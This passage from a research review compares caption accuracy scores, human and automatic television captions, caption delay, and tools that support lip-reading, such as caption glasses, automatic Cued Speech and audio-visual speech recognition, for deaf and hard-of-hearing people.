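N is the number of words spoken and n is the number of errors. A higher score means a worse caption. In the pharmacist's sentence, the caption with two errors has the smaller divisor, so it gets a worse score for the same impact. Even if the software gave "not" the maximum unpredictability of 1, the caption that reversed the advice would get the worse score only if "tablets" rated below about 0.74. Many nouns could follow "take the", so "tablets" might well rate higher than that, and the dangerous caption would then get the better score even though the metric was designed to measure severity.

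ACE2 replaced the original word counts with a neural language model, which takes more of the context into account. Kafle and Huenerfauth (2019) explain in *Predicting the Understandability of Imperfect English Captions for People Who Are Deaf* that ACE2 also spreads the effect of each error to the words around it. For example, if "kitchen area" becomes "kitten area", the reader loses the clue needed to make sense of "area". ACE2 scores one sentence at a time, and researchers average the scores over a longer passage, so one very bad sentence among fifty good ones barely changes the average.

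| | WER | ACE2 | NER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs errors by severity | No | Yes, by software | Yes, by assessors |
| Counts punctuation, speaker labels and sounds | No | No | Yes |
| Accepts harmless paraphrase | No | Partly | Yes |
| Includes caption delay | No | No | No, though assessors may comment on it |
| Human work needed | Correct transcript | Transcript, and matching it to the captions sentence by sentence | Transcript, recording and trained assessors |

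### What a pass mark of 98 allows

Ten minutes of captions at 150 words a minute contain 1,500 words. They can lose 30 points and still score 98, which allows 120 minor errors or 30 serious ones. Real captions contain far more minor errors than serious ones, but captions that pass can still contain a serious error, such as one that reverses an instruction.

Two captioning methods can have very different scores but similar numbers of serious errors. *The accuracy of automatic and human live captions in English* (Romero-Fresco and Fresno, 2023) reports a 2020 comparison commissioned by Vitac, an American captioning company. Stenographers, respeakers and speech recognisers each produced an hour of captions in total, from the same three clips. The stenographers made 307 errors and averaged 99.1, the respeakers made 438 and averaged 98.6, and the recognisers made 1,295 and averaged 96.3. Serious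 errors made up 4, 3 and 1 per cent of these totals, or roughly a dozen for each method. The recognisers lost points mainly on minor and standard errors. In another comparison a year later, however, automatic captions had about 18 serious errors in half an hour of television, while the broadcast human captions had about two.

Scores also depend heavily on how strictly assessors treat punctuation. In a 2018 test for the British broadcaster Sky, punctuation accounted for 44 per cent of the errors in automatic captions. When Romero-Fresco and Fresno left these errors out, the automatic captions' average score rose from 95.7 to 97.3. The respeakers had scored 97.0 with punctuation included. Most of the punctuation errors were minor, but several missing full stops in a row made it hard to see where one idea ended and the next began.

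Canada has tried two of these scores in regulation. It first set a target based on word error rate, but withdrew it in 2016 because live captioners could not meet it. Its regulator then had 11 hearing and 10 deaf or hard-of-hearing people trained to use a Canadian version of NER. The trial found that trained assessors produced consistent results in line with viewers' impressions, and since 2019 broadcasters have had to score at least 98 on this measure. Each broadcaster submits two programmes a month. Two broadcasters that used automatic captions raised their averages from 97.7 and just under 98 to 98.3 in the second year, after measures such as adding local names to the software and loading news scripts before a broadcast. Romero-Fresco trained the Canadian assessors and co-created NER, so he has an interest in its success.

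### Earlier tests against readers' opinions

A caption score is useful only if it reflects how well the captions work for readers. In a 2017 study, Kafle and Huenerfauth showed 30 deaf and hard-of-hearing people 45 pairs of captions. Both captions in a pair had the same WER, but one had a better ACE score. Participants rated that caption more useful, by a median of 2.5 points on a ten-point scale. The correlation between scores and ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, was 0.74 for ACE and 0.11 for WER.

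That comparison is much weaker evidence against WER than it appears. Every caption in the study had a WER between 25 and 30 per cent, which left little variation in WER to correlate with the ratings. The researchers had also chosen caption pairs with different ACE scores, and participants could see the correct sentence at the top of the screen, which real caption readers cannot. Kafle and Huenerfauth reported in 2019 that ACE2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the ratings from this first study. In a new test, in which 12 deaf and hard-of-hearing people rated 60 captions from three recognisers, its correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.39 for the original ACE.

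Television captions were a harder test, because human captioners paraphrase and omit things as well as making mistakes. The first large comparison came from Gallaudet University, which mainly serves deaf and hard-of-hearing students. In *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television*, Arroyo Chavez, Feanny and colleagues began with a pilot in which 22 deaf and hard-of-hearing people rated 20 silent clips from 1 to 7. Sixteen clips had their original broadcast captions, delays included, and four had professional captions made afterwards. The broadcast captions averaged 3.09 and the professional ones only 5.28. The maker of the professional captions advertised them as 99 per cent accurate, but some participants reported errors in all four clips.

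For the main study, the team recruited 54 deaf and hard-of-hearing people and 17 hearing people, restored the sound and removed the delay. It also tested two caption displays: roll-up captions, which scroll as on live television, and pop-on captions, which appear a few lines at a time. Depending on the display, the correlations with quality ratings were 0.36 and 0.44 for WER, and 0.63 and 0.53 for ACE2. (The correlations are negative because higher WER and ACE2 scores mean worse captions, but the minus signs are omitted here and below.) Participants' scores on a short English test had little relationship with their ratings, although nearly all participants described their English as good.

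The ratings of single clips followed the scores only loosely. Two Fox News clips had almost the same WER, 52 and 53 per cent, but with pop-on captions one had an average quality rating of 5.38 and the other 1.17. Some of this difference is probably due to chance, because only about six to eight people rated each version of a clip. Viewers also complained that they couldn't tell who was speaking, that the text went by too fast, or that it covered a headline or the score of a match. None of the study's caption scores measured these problems.

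Arroyo Chavez and colleagues also tried a version of WER that gave more weight to the types of error viewers had called severe in an earlier survey. Its scores correlated at 0.96 with plain WER. In a clip of 20 to 40 seconds, captions with many harmless errors tend to have many harmful ones too, so weighting changes the ranking very little. Severity matters much more for a single sentence, such as the pharmacist's.

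### The 2026 Gallaudet study

The 2024 study included no automatic captions, as far as its researchers knew. In 2026 Thompson and colleagues, a Gallaudet team with several of the same members, published a larger study that did. They recorded 70 clips of live news, financial programmes, sport, talk shows and competitions from cable television in Washington. Each clip lasted at most two minutes and existed in four versions:

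- the broadcast captions with their original delay, which averaged 8.5 seconds
- the broadcast captions synchronised with the sound
- automatic captions from AppTek, which supplies American broadcasters, synchronised with the sound
- the same automatic captions with a delay of about two seconds

Human captioners probably produced most of the broadcast captions, but only the broadcasters know which ones.

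The team verified participants' identities in short video calls or recruited them in person, because paid online surveys attract impostors. Most of the 216 participants were deaf or hard of hearing, but 28 were hearing people who used captions regularly. Each person watched 16 clips, four in each version, and 86 people repeated the survey with new clips, for a total of 4,832 sets of ratings. After each clip, participants rated caption quality and how much they had understood, both from 1 to 7. They could read the questions in English or watch them in ASL, choose whether to have the sound on, and change the captions' size, colour and position.

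| | Broadcast captions | Automatic captions |
|---|---|---|
| WER (lower is better) | 33.8% | 17.2% |
| ACE2 (lower is better) | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| NER score (higher is better) | 95.3 | 94.3 |
| Clips that reached 98 on NER | 11 of 70 | 4 of 70 |
| Quality rating, synchronised | 5.09 | 5.20 |
| Quality rating, delayed | 3.66 | 4.81 |
| Understanding rating, synchronised | 5.65 | 5.70 |
| Understanding rating, delayed | 4.74 | 5.49 |

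With the delay removed, viewers rated automatic and broadcast captions about equally. The difference in quality was a tenth of a point and the difference in understanding was even smaller, and both could be due to chance. The automatic captions scored about twice as well on WER and better by a smaller margin on ACE2, while the broadcast captions scored slightly better on NER. NER's average gap was therefore the closest to viewers' ratings, though NER rated automatic captions more harshly than viewers did.

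An average gap shows only whether a score favours one kind of caption. A useful score should also separate good clips from bad ones within each kind, and here all three did much worse on automatic captions:

| Correlation with quality ratings, synchronised captions | Broadcast | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| WER | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| ACE2 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| NER | 0.65 | 0.38 |

Judging by the squared correlations, WER accounts for 47 per cent of the variation in ratings among the broadcast clips but only 15 per cent among the automatic ones. ACE2, designed for automatic captions, accounts for 8 per cent of the variation among the automatic clips. Thompson and colleagues conclude that none of the scores is "technology-neutral", meaning that the same score can represent different quality depending on how the captions were produced.

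Part of the drop for WER is statistical, because its scores varied less among the automatic clips and a narrower range tends to weaken a correlation. A standard correction for this would raise the automatic figure from 0.39 to about 0.5, still well below 0.69. A narrower range can't explain the drop for NER, whose scores varied more among the automatic clips than among the broadcast ones. The conclusion therefore seems sound, at least for this supplier's captions.

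Among broadcast captions, the ACE2 result closely matches the earlier study's, but the WER result is much stronger. Thompson and colleagues suggest that their larger sample made the result less sensitive to individual clips. Each version of a clip received about 17 ratings, roughly twice as many as before, so the averages were less noisy. On this evidence, ACE2 and NER have no clear advantage over the much cheaper WER for ranking whole television clips.

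### Why half the word errors did not mean better ratings

The most likely explanation is that human and automatic captions contain different kinds of errors, and WER counts only some of them. A human captioner who falls behind may skip or shorten a sentence. Each omitted word counts as an error, so leaving out a twelve-word sentence adds twelve errors even if it repeated what the presenter had just said. In the 2018 Sky test, respeakers cut 39 per cent of the words, mostly to keep up. A recogniser rarely condenses anything, but it may run two people's remarks together without a label or put a full stop in the middle of a sentence, and WER counts neither as an error.

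The errors the NER assessors found fit this account. Missing passages were among the most common problems in the broadcast captions. In the automatic captions, many errors involved sounds, unfamiliar names, wrong punctuation or missing speaker labels. For one news clip, the broadcast captions had a WER of 27.9 per cent but passed the NER test with 98.1, while the automatic captions had a WER of only 4.7 per cent but failed with 97.0.

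The ratings may also be equal because viewers who can't hear the programme don't know when the captions leave out a sentence, and so can't mark them down for it. In that case, the captions may have differed in how much information they gave viewers despite the equal ratings. The study can't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that the missing words didn't matter.

Viewers' ratings did sometimes reflect large differences in accuracy. In the financial programmes, broadcast captions had a WER of 44.6 per cent and automatic ones 9.8 per cent, and viewers rated the broadcast captions much lower, with or without delay. In the competition programmes, the two kinds had similar WERs of 27 and 30 per cent, and the broadcast captions had the better NER score in all 14 clips. An average over many kinds of speech could therefore mislead a hospital or school, which would do better to test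 captions on its own conversations.

### How delay changed the ratings

Delay lowered the quality rating of broadcast captions by 1.4 points and that of automatic captions by 0.4. Among the broadcast clips, longer delays tended to bring larger drops (a correlation of 0.55). When both kinds had their usual delays, viewers in this study rated the automatic captions more than a point higher, almost entirely because they appeared sooner.

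The 57 participants who were hard of hearing, had lost their hearing later in life or described themselves as having hearing loss took about two points off broadcast captions for delay. The 126 deaf participants also disliked the delay but took off fewer points. Hard-of-hearing and hearing viewers, who were the most bothered by the two-second delay, also preferred automatic captions more strongly than deaf viewers did.

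The reason is probably that more than half of the participants listened to the audio while reading, though deaf participants were less likely to do so. Someone who catches part of a sentence by ear and reads the same sentence eight seconds later has to follow two parts of the conversation at once. Lip-readers have the same problem when the captions fall out of sync with the speaker's lips. One participant described giving up on the captions and relying on hearing, "which we know is not reliable". Another would accept incomplete captions if they were in sync. People who follow only the text avoid this problem, but they can still see a crowd cheer several seconds before they read why.

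The study doesn't show at what point delay becomes a serious problem, because it tested delays of about two seconds for automatic captions and mostly much longer ones for broadcast captions. The two-second delay was also almost perfectly steady, and the researchers added it to finished text. Live automatic captions, by contrast, can speed up, stall and change words the viewer has already read.

Thompson and colleagues argue that American regulators should deal with delay before they adopt any accuracy score. They also warn that if a score is compulsory, broadcasters may work to raise it and stop asking what viewers need. Viewers' ratings of the same clip often varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.5 to 2 points or more, so no single threshold can suit everyone. Canada's experience supports a rule, since the steps that raised broadcasters' scores, such as adding local names, also help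 viewers directly. The Gallaudet team proposes measuring how completely captions record the speech, speakers and sounds, and leaving the display and any shortening to each viewer's device.

### Limits of the evidence from ratings

Participants in the 2026 study rated how much they thought they had understood, but the researchers did not test their comprehension. This matters most for serious errors, which by GALMA's definition look correct. A customer who reads "You should take the tablets with grapefruit juice" has no reason to doubt it, because the sentence is clear and grammatical. He might rate both its quality and his understanding at 7. Researchers would have to test what people understood to find out whether they were misled, although ratings can still show that captions are irritating or hard to follow.

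Watching television also differs from taking part in a conversation because viewers don't have to reply. Participants in this study could replay a clip as often as they liked, whereas a patient talking to a doctor has to reply promptly but can ask the doctor to repeat something. Television viewers can often work out a doubtful word from the pictures. People speaking on television also usually have good microphones, yet the automatic captions' average WER of 17 per cent was similar to what Hughes and her colleagues found in staged medical appointments.

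The sample was also unusually well educated. Some 77 per cent had at least a bachelor's degree and 87 per cent rated their English highly, so the results may not apply to people who find written English difficult. Hard-of-hearing people and non-signers were underrepresented, and all the automatic captions came from one company.

Finally, 72 per cent of the participants used ASL, but none of the clips had an interpreter. The study compares only types of English text, so it can't show whether the signers would have understood an ASL interpretation of the same programmes better, or preferred it.

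## Tools that support lip-reading

Captions and lip-reading tend to go wrong on different words, so a person who uses both can often correct one with the other. Suppose a manager in a noisy canteen tells a deaf colleague, "Pat has three weeks in June," and the caption reads "Pat has free weeks in June" because "three" and "free" sound alike over the noise. The colleague can see that the manager said "three", because the tip of the tongue comes between the teeth for "th", whereas the lower lip touches the upper teeth for "f". "Pat" looks the same as "Matt" on the manager's lips, but the caption shows which name he said.

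The manager's face also shows things that the text does not, such as whether he is joking, whether he has finished and whether he or somebody else is speaking. *Preliminary Evaluation of Automated Speech Recognition Apps* gives such non-verbal cues as a reason people with hearing loss may want to lip-read as well as read a transcript. It also warns that a badly designed transcript can interfere with lip-reading.

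### Looking at the face or reading the text

People see fine detail only in a small area around the point they are looking at, so the deaf colleague can't lip-read the manager while she reads a caption on her tablet, even if his face is still in view. Delay makes it harder to check the caption against his lips. At an ordinary lecturing speed of about 150 words a minute, a caption that runs one second late shows "free" while the manager is saying "June". To notice the mistake, she has to remember a lip movement from a second ago, and she misses whatever he says while she reads.

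There is little direct evidence on where lip-readers look. Perea Pérez, Hartley and colleagues (2025), in *Preferences and Listening Efficiency of Adults With Cochlear Implants During Online Communication*, describe an earlier eye-tracking study of six hearing people who watched videos with and without captions. With captions, viewers mainly read, though people accustomed to lip-reading spent more time looking at the actors' lips. Another study they cite found that captions had little effect on how much people with hearing loss took in overall, and mostly moved their attention from the picture to the text.

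Their own experiment suggests that the text is usually worth the extra attention it takes, at least when it is correct. Fifty adults with cochlear implants and 50 hearing adults of similar age took part at home, on their own computers and tablets. They first watched three recorded video calls and could switch between sound alone, sound with the speakers' faces, and both with automatic captions. Depending on the call, 63 to 92 per cent of the implant users preferred the captions, while most hearing participants preferred the faces without them. The 92 per cent was for a call with poor sound, a dim picture and people talking over each other. Some implant users complained that the captions gave them one more thing to attend to.

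Participants then saw or heard 60 sentences from BBC programmes, each about two and a half seconds long, and identified three words from each, choosing every word from four options. The researchers combined speed and accuracy into a measure of "listening efficiency". Implant users reached about 60 per cent of the hearing group's efficiency with sound alone, 70 per cent with the speaker's face and 80 per cent with the face and captions.

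These conditions favoured captions. The captions in this part of the experiment contained no errors and appeared word by word as the speaker talked. The speakers faced the camera and kept their heads fairly still, and the text overlaid the bottom of the same picture. Participants also chose their answers from written words, which they could match to the captions. They still did worse than the hearing group, which suggests that following a voice, a face and a line of text together takes effort even when the text is perfect.

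### Adding imperfect text to speech

Captions that get a quarter of the words wrong can still help people who hear part of what a speaker says. In *The Influence of Age, Hearing, and Working Memory*, Zekveld, Kramer and colleagues (2009) tested 30 middle-aged adults with hearing loss, 22 middle-aged adults with normal hearing and 22 young adults with normal hearing. They measured how much noise participants could tolerate and still understand spoken sentences, with and without subtitles from a speech recogniser. The subtitles helped at every level of accuracy and delay tested. When about 74 per cent of the subtitled words were correct, participants could tolerate roughly two decibels more noise, or about 1.6 times the noise power.

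The subtitles helped more when they were more accurate. Delays made them less helpful and made listening more effortful. People who understood least from the sound alone gained the most from the subtitles, while older participants and those with a smaller working memory found them more tiring to use. Working memory matters because a listener has to remember a half-heard word until its subtitle arrives.

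Speech recognisers have improved greatly since 2009, but 74 per cent is still a realistic accuracy to test, because several current streaming services did no better on Tu and colleagues' meeting recordings.

Zekveld and colleagues' participants had no face to watch, so they lost nothing by looking at the subtitles. Imperfect subtitles gave them a benefit of about two decibels, while seeing the speaker gave the implant users whom Schneider and colleagues tested a benefit of 3.5 decibels. The comparison is rough because the studies used different sentences and listeners, but it suggests that someone who looks away from a clear face to read poor captions may lose as much as they gain.

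*The effect of modality onset asynchrony and processing time* cites evidence that text generally improves both the recognition of degraded speech and later memory for it, but that transcription errors can significantly impair both. A listener who half-hears "three" and then reads "free" may well trust the text over what she heard.

### Captions in glasses

Caption glasses show text within the wearer's view of the room, so the eyes don't have to move as far between the captions and the speaker's mouth. A phone or remote server produces the captions, and a small display reflects them into one or both eyes, so the text appears to float in front of the wearer.

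Samaradiyakara, Pathirage and colleagues (2025) report in *Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience* that the position of the text matters a good deal. They worked with pupils at a Sri Lankan school for the deaf, using a cheap transparent headset that reflects a smartphone's screen. A commercial speech recogniser supplied captions in Sinhala. Eight pupils tried a first version that showed four lines of text, about 20 words, and most found it slow and tiring to read. One complained that "consistently shifting my eyes between lip-reading and text reading slows me down". The pupils asked for no more than two lines of three words each, close to the speaker's mouth.

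In the next test, 24 pupils aged 13 to 19 read captions while a teacher presented passages from a school textbook. Each pupil tried four positions and rated them from 1 to 5:

| Position of the captions | Understanding | Reading speed | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly below the speaker's face | 4.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| To the right of the face | 4.2 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| To the left of the face | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
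| Conventional position at the bottom of the view | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.9 |

All three caption positions near the face scored better for understanding than the conventional one, and pupils ranked the position below the face first. The differences in comfort could be due to chance. Text below the face partly covers the speaker's body but leaves the mouth clear, and pupils can read it with a short downward glance. They still have to choose between reading the captions and watching the lips, though, and one pupil preferred "to focus on either captions or lips at a time".

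Pupils also wanted to know which words to distrust, so that they could watch the teacher's lips for them. Samaradiyakara and colleagues marked every word for which the recogniser's confidence score fell below 99.5 per cent. A red wavy line, familiar from spelling checkers, was the most popular of five designs and distracted pupils less than bold type or an angry-face symbol. Such marks help only if the confidence scores are a good guide to the recogniser's mistakes. If the recogniser assigned a high probability to "free", the colleague in the canteen would see no wavy line and have no reason to look for the "th".

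At the end, 21 of the 24 pupils preferred to use the system in class. This is encouraging but limited evidence. In the placement test, the pupils judged their own understanding of the passages. The test compared positions within the same headset, so it doesn't show whether glasses work better than a tablet next to the teacher. A teacher reading a textbook aloud is also much easier to caption than a discussion.

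In a discussion, the glasses also need to show who is speaking. One method uses several microphones on the frame. A voice from the wearer's left reaches the left-hand microphone first, and with microphones 14 centimetres apart the difference is up to 0.4 milliseconds, which is enough for software to estimate the direction. This works poorly when two people sit in the same direction or when the walls echo. Another method uses a camera to find the faces in view and checks whose mouth is moving in time with the sound. The software can then put the text beside the speaker's face, or show an arrow pointing towards someone out of view. A simpler method gives each speaker a colour. *Preliminary Evaluation of Automated Speech Recognition Apps* mentions the captioning app Ava as an example and suggests that colours may help a reader find the speaker's face.

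Glasses also pick up the wearer's own voice. Some of the Sri Lankan pupils read aloud to practise speaking, and then found their own words mixed in with the teacher's. They suggested showing their own speech in green or leaving it out.

Liaqat argues in *Evaluating Usability of a Real Time Augmented Reality Audio Captioning System* that delay may bother people more in glasses than on a separate screen, because the late captions appear next to lips that are already forming other words. Liaqat also notes that researchers had not established how much delay wearers will accept. Better placement doesn't restore tone of voice either. *Augmenting Captions with Emotional Cues* (2025) describes a display that adds emotional cues to the text, which could help wearers who can't study the speaker's expression while reading.

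### Automatic cueing

Automatic cueing shows lip-readers hand cues instead of text. Software recognises the speech sounds and draws the matching Cued Speech handshape beside the speaker's mouth. The hand and lips are close together and each supplies part of the same syllable, so an experienced cue reader can take in both without looking away. The method also suits children who can't yet read.

Cornett, the inventor of Cued Speech, tried to build such a device in the 1970s. His Autocuer used an eyeglass lens to project simple symbols into the wearer's view, made from the same kind of segments as the digits on a calculator. Bratakos, Duchnowski and Braida (1998) describe its results in *Toward the Automatic Generation of Cued Speech*. When people prepared the symbols by hand from pictures of the sound, participants who had trained for about 40 hours recognised 84 per cent of isolated words,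 up from 63 per cent by lip-reading alone. When the device's own speech analyser produced the symbols, they did no better than by lip-reading alone. Neither set of symbols helped significantly with words in short phrases. A later version of the analyser still missed a third of all speech sounds.

Bratakos and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) then asked how good a recogniser would have to be. They laid pictures of cueing hands over silent videos of a speaker and added errors and delays. The participants in the first round were four young adults, deaf since infancy, who had used Cued Speech for many years. They wrote down sentences that gave few clues from context, such as "Glue the sheet to the dark blue background", and the researchers counted how many key words each person got right.

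| What participants saw | Wrong speech sounds | Delay of the cues | Key words correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lips only | – | – | 25% |
| Lips and a human cuer | – | – | 79% |
| Lips and artificial cues | almost none | none | 73% |
| Lips and artificial cues | 10% | none | 59% |
| Lips and artificial cues | 20% | none | 49% |
| Lips and artificial cues | 20% | 0.03 seconds | 49% |
| Lips and artificial cues | 20% | 0.10 seconds | 37% |
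| Lips and artificial cues | 10% | 0.17 seconds | 35% |

Even with a fifth of the sounds wrong, the cues nearly doubled the score for lip-reading alone. Delay harmed the cues far more than it harms captions. With one sound in ten wrong, cues that arrived on time added 34 percentage points, but the same cues a sixth of a second late added only 10. The speaker produced about three and a half cues a second, so with that delay, more than half of each handshape appeared during the lip movements of the next syllable, and the reader combined the two.

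In a second round, Bratakos and colleagues used the output of a real recogniser they had trained on this speaker's voice. It got about a fifth of the sounds wrong, yet participants recognised 70 per cent of key words, compared with 36 per cent from the lips alone. They had scored only 60 per cent when the researchers added a similar number of errors at random and made the timing slightly uneven. A real recogniser's errors may do less harm because it often confuses two sounds that share a handshape, which leaves the cue correct. The researchers also tried outlining doubtful cues in red, much as the Sri Lankan pupils wanted for doubtful words. Because recognisers often mark correct sounds as doubtful, the researchers outlined as many correct cues as wrong ones. Scores did not improve, perhaps because participants distrusted every outlined cue.

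The real recogniser in that test worked on recordings, with no time limit. *Development of speechreading supplements based on automatic speech recognition* (Duchnowski, Lum and colleagues, 2000) describes the system the MIT group later built, which produced cues while the speaker was talking. With its cues, experienced cue readers recognised about two thirds of the key words in low-context sentences, compared with about one third by lip-reading alone.

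The system achieved this by delaying the video of the speaker. *Automatic cueing of speech*, the patent by Braida, Sexton and colleagues, describes the method. A camera films the speaker while a computer identifies each sound from the microphone and when it began. The computer holds each frame for two seconds and draws the correct hand cue on it before showing it on a screen. It delays the sound by the same two seconds for viewers who have some hearing. The lips, hand and voice therefore match, but the viewer sees everything two seconds late. This could work for a lecture, but in a conversation across a table, the colleague would have to ignore the manager's real face and would answer every question late.

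Faster recognisers don't fully solve this problem. Most current streaming models wait 0.4 to 0.74 seconds for more sound, several times the delay that spoiled the cues in the MIT tests. A human cuer knows what she is about to say and moves her hand slightly before the sound, and the MIT group found that artificial cues also worked better when the hand arrived about a tenth of a second early. Software that waits for the sound can't show the hand early beside a live face.

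*Bridging the Gap* (Bigi, 2025) describes free software for French that works only on recordings. It takes a video, its sound and a correct transcript, and adds a drawn hand that makes the cues of French Cued Speech. Eight deaf adults fluent in French Cued Speech watched silent clips and wrote down what they understood. They got 80.7 per cent of words right with the automatic hand and 92.3 per cent with a professional cuer. Missing words accounted for much of the difference, and participants found fast speech especially hard. A plain yellow cartoon hand seemed to work better than photographs of a real one, but only two people compared them. Because the software started from a correct transcript, the test measured how readable the hand was but not how well the system would cope with speech recognition errors.

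Other researchers have replaced the handmade rules with neural networks. Sankar, Lenglet and colleagues (2025) generate both the hand and the lip movements from text in *Cued Speech Generation Leveraging a Pre-trained Audiovisual Text-to-Speech Model*. A program that recognises Cued Speech decoded about 77 per cent of the sounds correctly, but this test did not involve deaf readers. Neither Bratakos and colleagues nor Bigi tested captions on the same sentences, so it remains unclear when a fluent cue reader who can also read text would be better off with automatic cues than with captions.

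Software can also draw a talking face for people to lip-read, which could help on a voice call. In an early Swedish test, *The synthetic face from a hearing impaired view* (1998), participants with hearing loss got 31 per cent of the answers right from a voice alone, 54 per cent with an animated face and 57 per cent with the speaker's real face. One profoundly deaf participant, however, recognised 82 per cent of key words with the real face but seemed to get very little from the animated one. Small errors in an animated mouth's movements may cause problems first for the people who rely most on lip-reading.

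### Machine lip-reading

Machine lip-reading, or visual speech recognition, turns silent video of a speaker into text. The software finds the face in each frame, crops a small square around the mouth and passes 25 of these squares a second to a neural network. A decoder then chooses likely words, as in an ordinary speech recogniser, but sounds that look alike are a difficulty for it, as they are for a human lip-reader.

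Developers usually test these systems on LRS3, a collection of clips from TED and TEDx talks. *The Lipreading Gap* (Jain and Harte, 2026) reports that the best systems now get fewer than 17 per cent of the words in LRS3 wrong. That is far better than the average early-deaf adult did in Auer and Bernstein's 2007 test, but the comparison favours the software because the sentences were different and developers train it on hundreds of hours of similar talks.

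Lip-reading systems' error rates rise sharply on less familiar videos. Djilali, Narayan and colleagues (2023), in *Do VSR Models Generalize Beyond LRS3?*, suspected that developers had tuned their systems too closely to the LRS3 test, which lasts only about an hour. They collected a new set of videos, WildVSR, by closely following the method used for LRS3, and every system they tried did much worse on it. *Diffusion Large Language Models for Visual Speech Recognition* (2026) reports error rates of 19.4 per cent on LRS3 and 39.9 per cent on WildVSR for one system. With its default settings, that system needed almost a second to process each second of video.

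Jain and Harte tested whether lip-reading software recognises lip movements or mostly predicts words from patterns in English. They used 2,189 silent clips of single words, without the context of a sentence. The best of the four systems recognised 35 per cent of the words, while the 410 people who had attempted them averaged 17 per cent. The other three systems got fewer whole words right than the people did. The people were native English speakers, not a group of skilled deaf lip-readers, so the result doesn't show that software outperforms the best human lip-readers.

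The software's mistakes often read like ordinary English. For the word "gondola", one system produced "you are still alive" and another "you are not alone". Errors depended more on how rarely a word had appeared in the training data than on how hard it was for people to see. Jain and Harte also wrote a simple program that received no video, only the first three sounds of each word, and guessed the rest. It got 41 per cent right. Because the program was given three correct sounds, this doesn't prove that the lip-reading systems make no use of lip movements. But it shows that a program can identify many words from a few sounds and a good knowledge of vocabulary, so a fluent transcript from silent video is poor evidence that the software recognised what the speaker said.

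### What a camera adds to captions

Lip-reading software is more useful when combined with sound. An audio-visual recogniser receives the microphone signal and video of the mouth. Noise doesn't affect the video, so the recogniser can use the lips to tell "three" from "free" when canteen noise covers the consonant.

The benefit can be large when other people are talking. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2025) describes a system that produces one set of possible transcripts from the sound and another from the lips, then uses a language model to combine them. On LRS3 talks with added noise, the error rate was 20.9 per cent from the sound alone and 10.5 per cent with the lips. In a babble of voices it fell from 32.4 to 14.9 per cent, but with background music it fell only from 7.6 to 5.7 per cent. Competing voices are hard to remove from a recording because they resemble the speaker's, whereas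 only one mouth in the picture matches the speaker.

Such tests generally start with a clear recording of a talk and add noise afterwards. *Robust LLM-based Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with Sparse Modality Alignment* (2026), for example, adds recorded babble to LRS3 at five levels. The speaker is still well lit and talks as if the room were quiet, whereas people in a real canteen raise their voices, lean in, turn to each other and eat.

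In *Candor-LR*, Jain, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) made a more realistic comparison. They used clips from 1,656 natural video calls between two people to test systems trained mainly on talks and interviews. They then retrained one system, AV-HuBERT, on a mixture of data that included the calls. The table shows the percentage of words each system got wrong.

| System | Input | Filmed talks (LRS3) | Video calls |
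|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-AVSR | Lips | 19.1% | 70.5% |
| | Sound | 1.0% | 17.3% |
| | Sound and lips | 0.9% | 16.7% |
| AV-HuBERT | Lips | 28.7% | 78.4% |
| | Sound | 2.0% | 24.3% |
| | Sound and lips | 1.5% | 22.8% |
| AV-HuBERT, retrained with video calls | Lips | 27.9% | 69.5% |
| | Sound | 2.4% | 16.4% |
| | Sound and lips | 1.4% | 9.8% |

Without retraining, adding video removed at most one or two errors per hundred words from the calls. After retraining, it removed between six and seven, even though the system still got more than two in three words wrong from lip movements alone. Inaccurate lip-reading can still reduce errors because it only has to help choose between words that the audio already makes likely.

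The 9.8 per cent figure is still optimistic for live use. Jain and colleagues took each person's voice from a separate track, which removed the other speaker, and cut the calls into phrases of at most five seconds. Their reference transcripts came from a commercial speech recogniser, so some correct words may count as errors, and the retrained system may have improved partly by learning to match that recogniser's output. The systems also worked on finished clips, while live captions must appear before the phrase is over.

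Adding a camera can make captions worse. Lin, Petridis and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing True Generalisability of Audio-Visual Speech Recognisers*, selected new YouTube clips that matched the LRS3 test in length, noise, speaking rate, head angle and the speakers' apparent age, gender and skin tone. Five leading systems had error rates of 0.8 to 1.5 per cent on LRS3 and 14.0 to 23.5 per cent on the matched clips. Most of them did worse with sound and lips together than with sound alone. A manual check of an hour of the machine-made reference transcripts found only 2.3 per cent of words wrong, too few to explain the rise in errors.

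Clips of less than three seconds were the hardest. With longer clips, four of the five systems made 24 to 47 per cent fewer errors, probably because they had more context. This is a problem in conversation, where many important replies are short, such as "Not yet" or "Two a day". The fifth system had a limit on how much text it could output, so it cut off longer sentences. When Lin and colleagues raised the limit, it began to hallucinate.

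*AVSRBench* (2026) found the same problem with GRID, a set of recorded commands such as "place white in i 6 now". These sentences make little sense, so the patterns of ordinary English lead the software to wrong guesses. Adding video raised the error rate of all three systems tested, in one case from 42 to 84 per cent. Using the lips alone, AV-HuBERT transcribed "place white in i 6 now" as "yeah i'm here's why i sit down". A recogniser has to weigh audio against video, and these systems evidently gave the video too much weight when the material was unfamiliar.

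In a group conversation, lip-reading tools also have to choose whose mouth to follow. *A Cocktail-Party Benchmark* (2025) introduces recordings of up to eight people holding up to four conversations at once, made with one 360-degree camera and one channel of sound. The software has to transcribe what each person says and work out who is talking to whom. *BUT System Description for CHiME-9 MCoRec Challenge* (2026), which describes an entry in the resulting competition, reports large improvements over the organisers' own system but notes that audio-visual models "often fail when applied to realistic, uncurated scenarios".

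Captioning software that uses a camera to read lips needs the same clear view of the mouth as a human lip-reader. If a speaker covers his mouth with a cup, it blocks the view for both, and the captions depend on the microphone alone.

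## Summarised, edited and corrected captions

Shorter captions give a lip-reader more time to watch the speaker's face. Someone who reads 220 words a minute needs about 49 seconds to read a minute of captions at 180 words a minute, which leaves 11 seconds for the face. If a captioner cuts the captions to 150 words a minute, 19 seconds are left. In both cases, moving the eyes back and forth takes up some of the remaining time. Someone who reads 140 words a minute can't keep up with either version.

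Television captioners have long shortened what people say. Arroyo Chavez and colleagues report that captioning guidelines assumed the average deaf or hard-of-hearing viewer read 140 words a minute, while hearing viewers kept up with speech at 170. Captioners therefore learned to paraphrase, cut repetition and choose common words.

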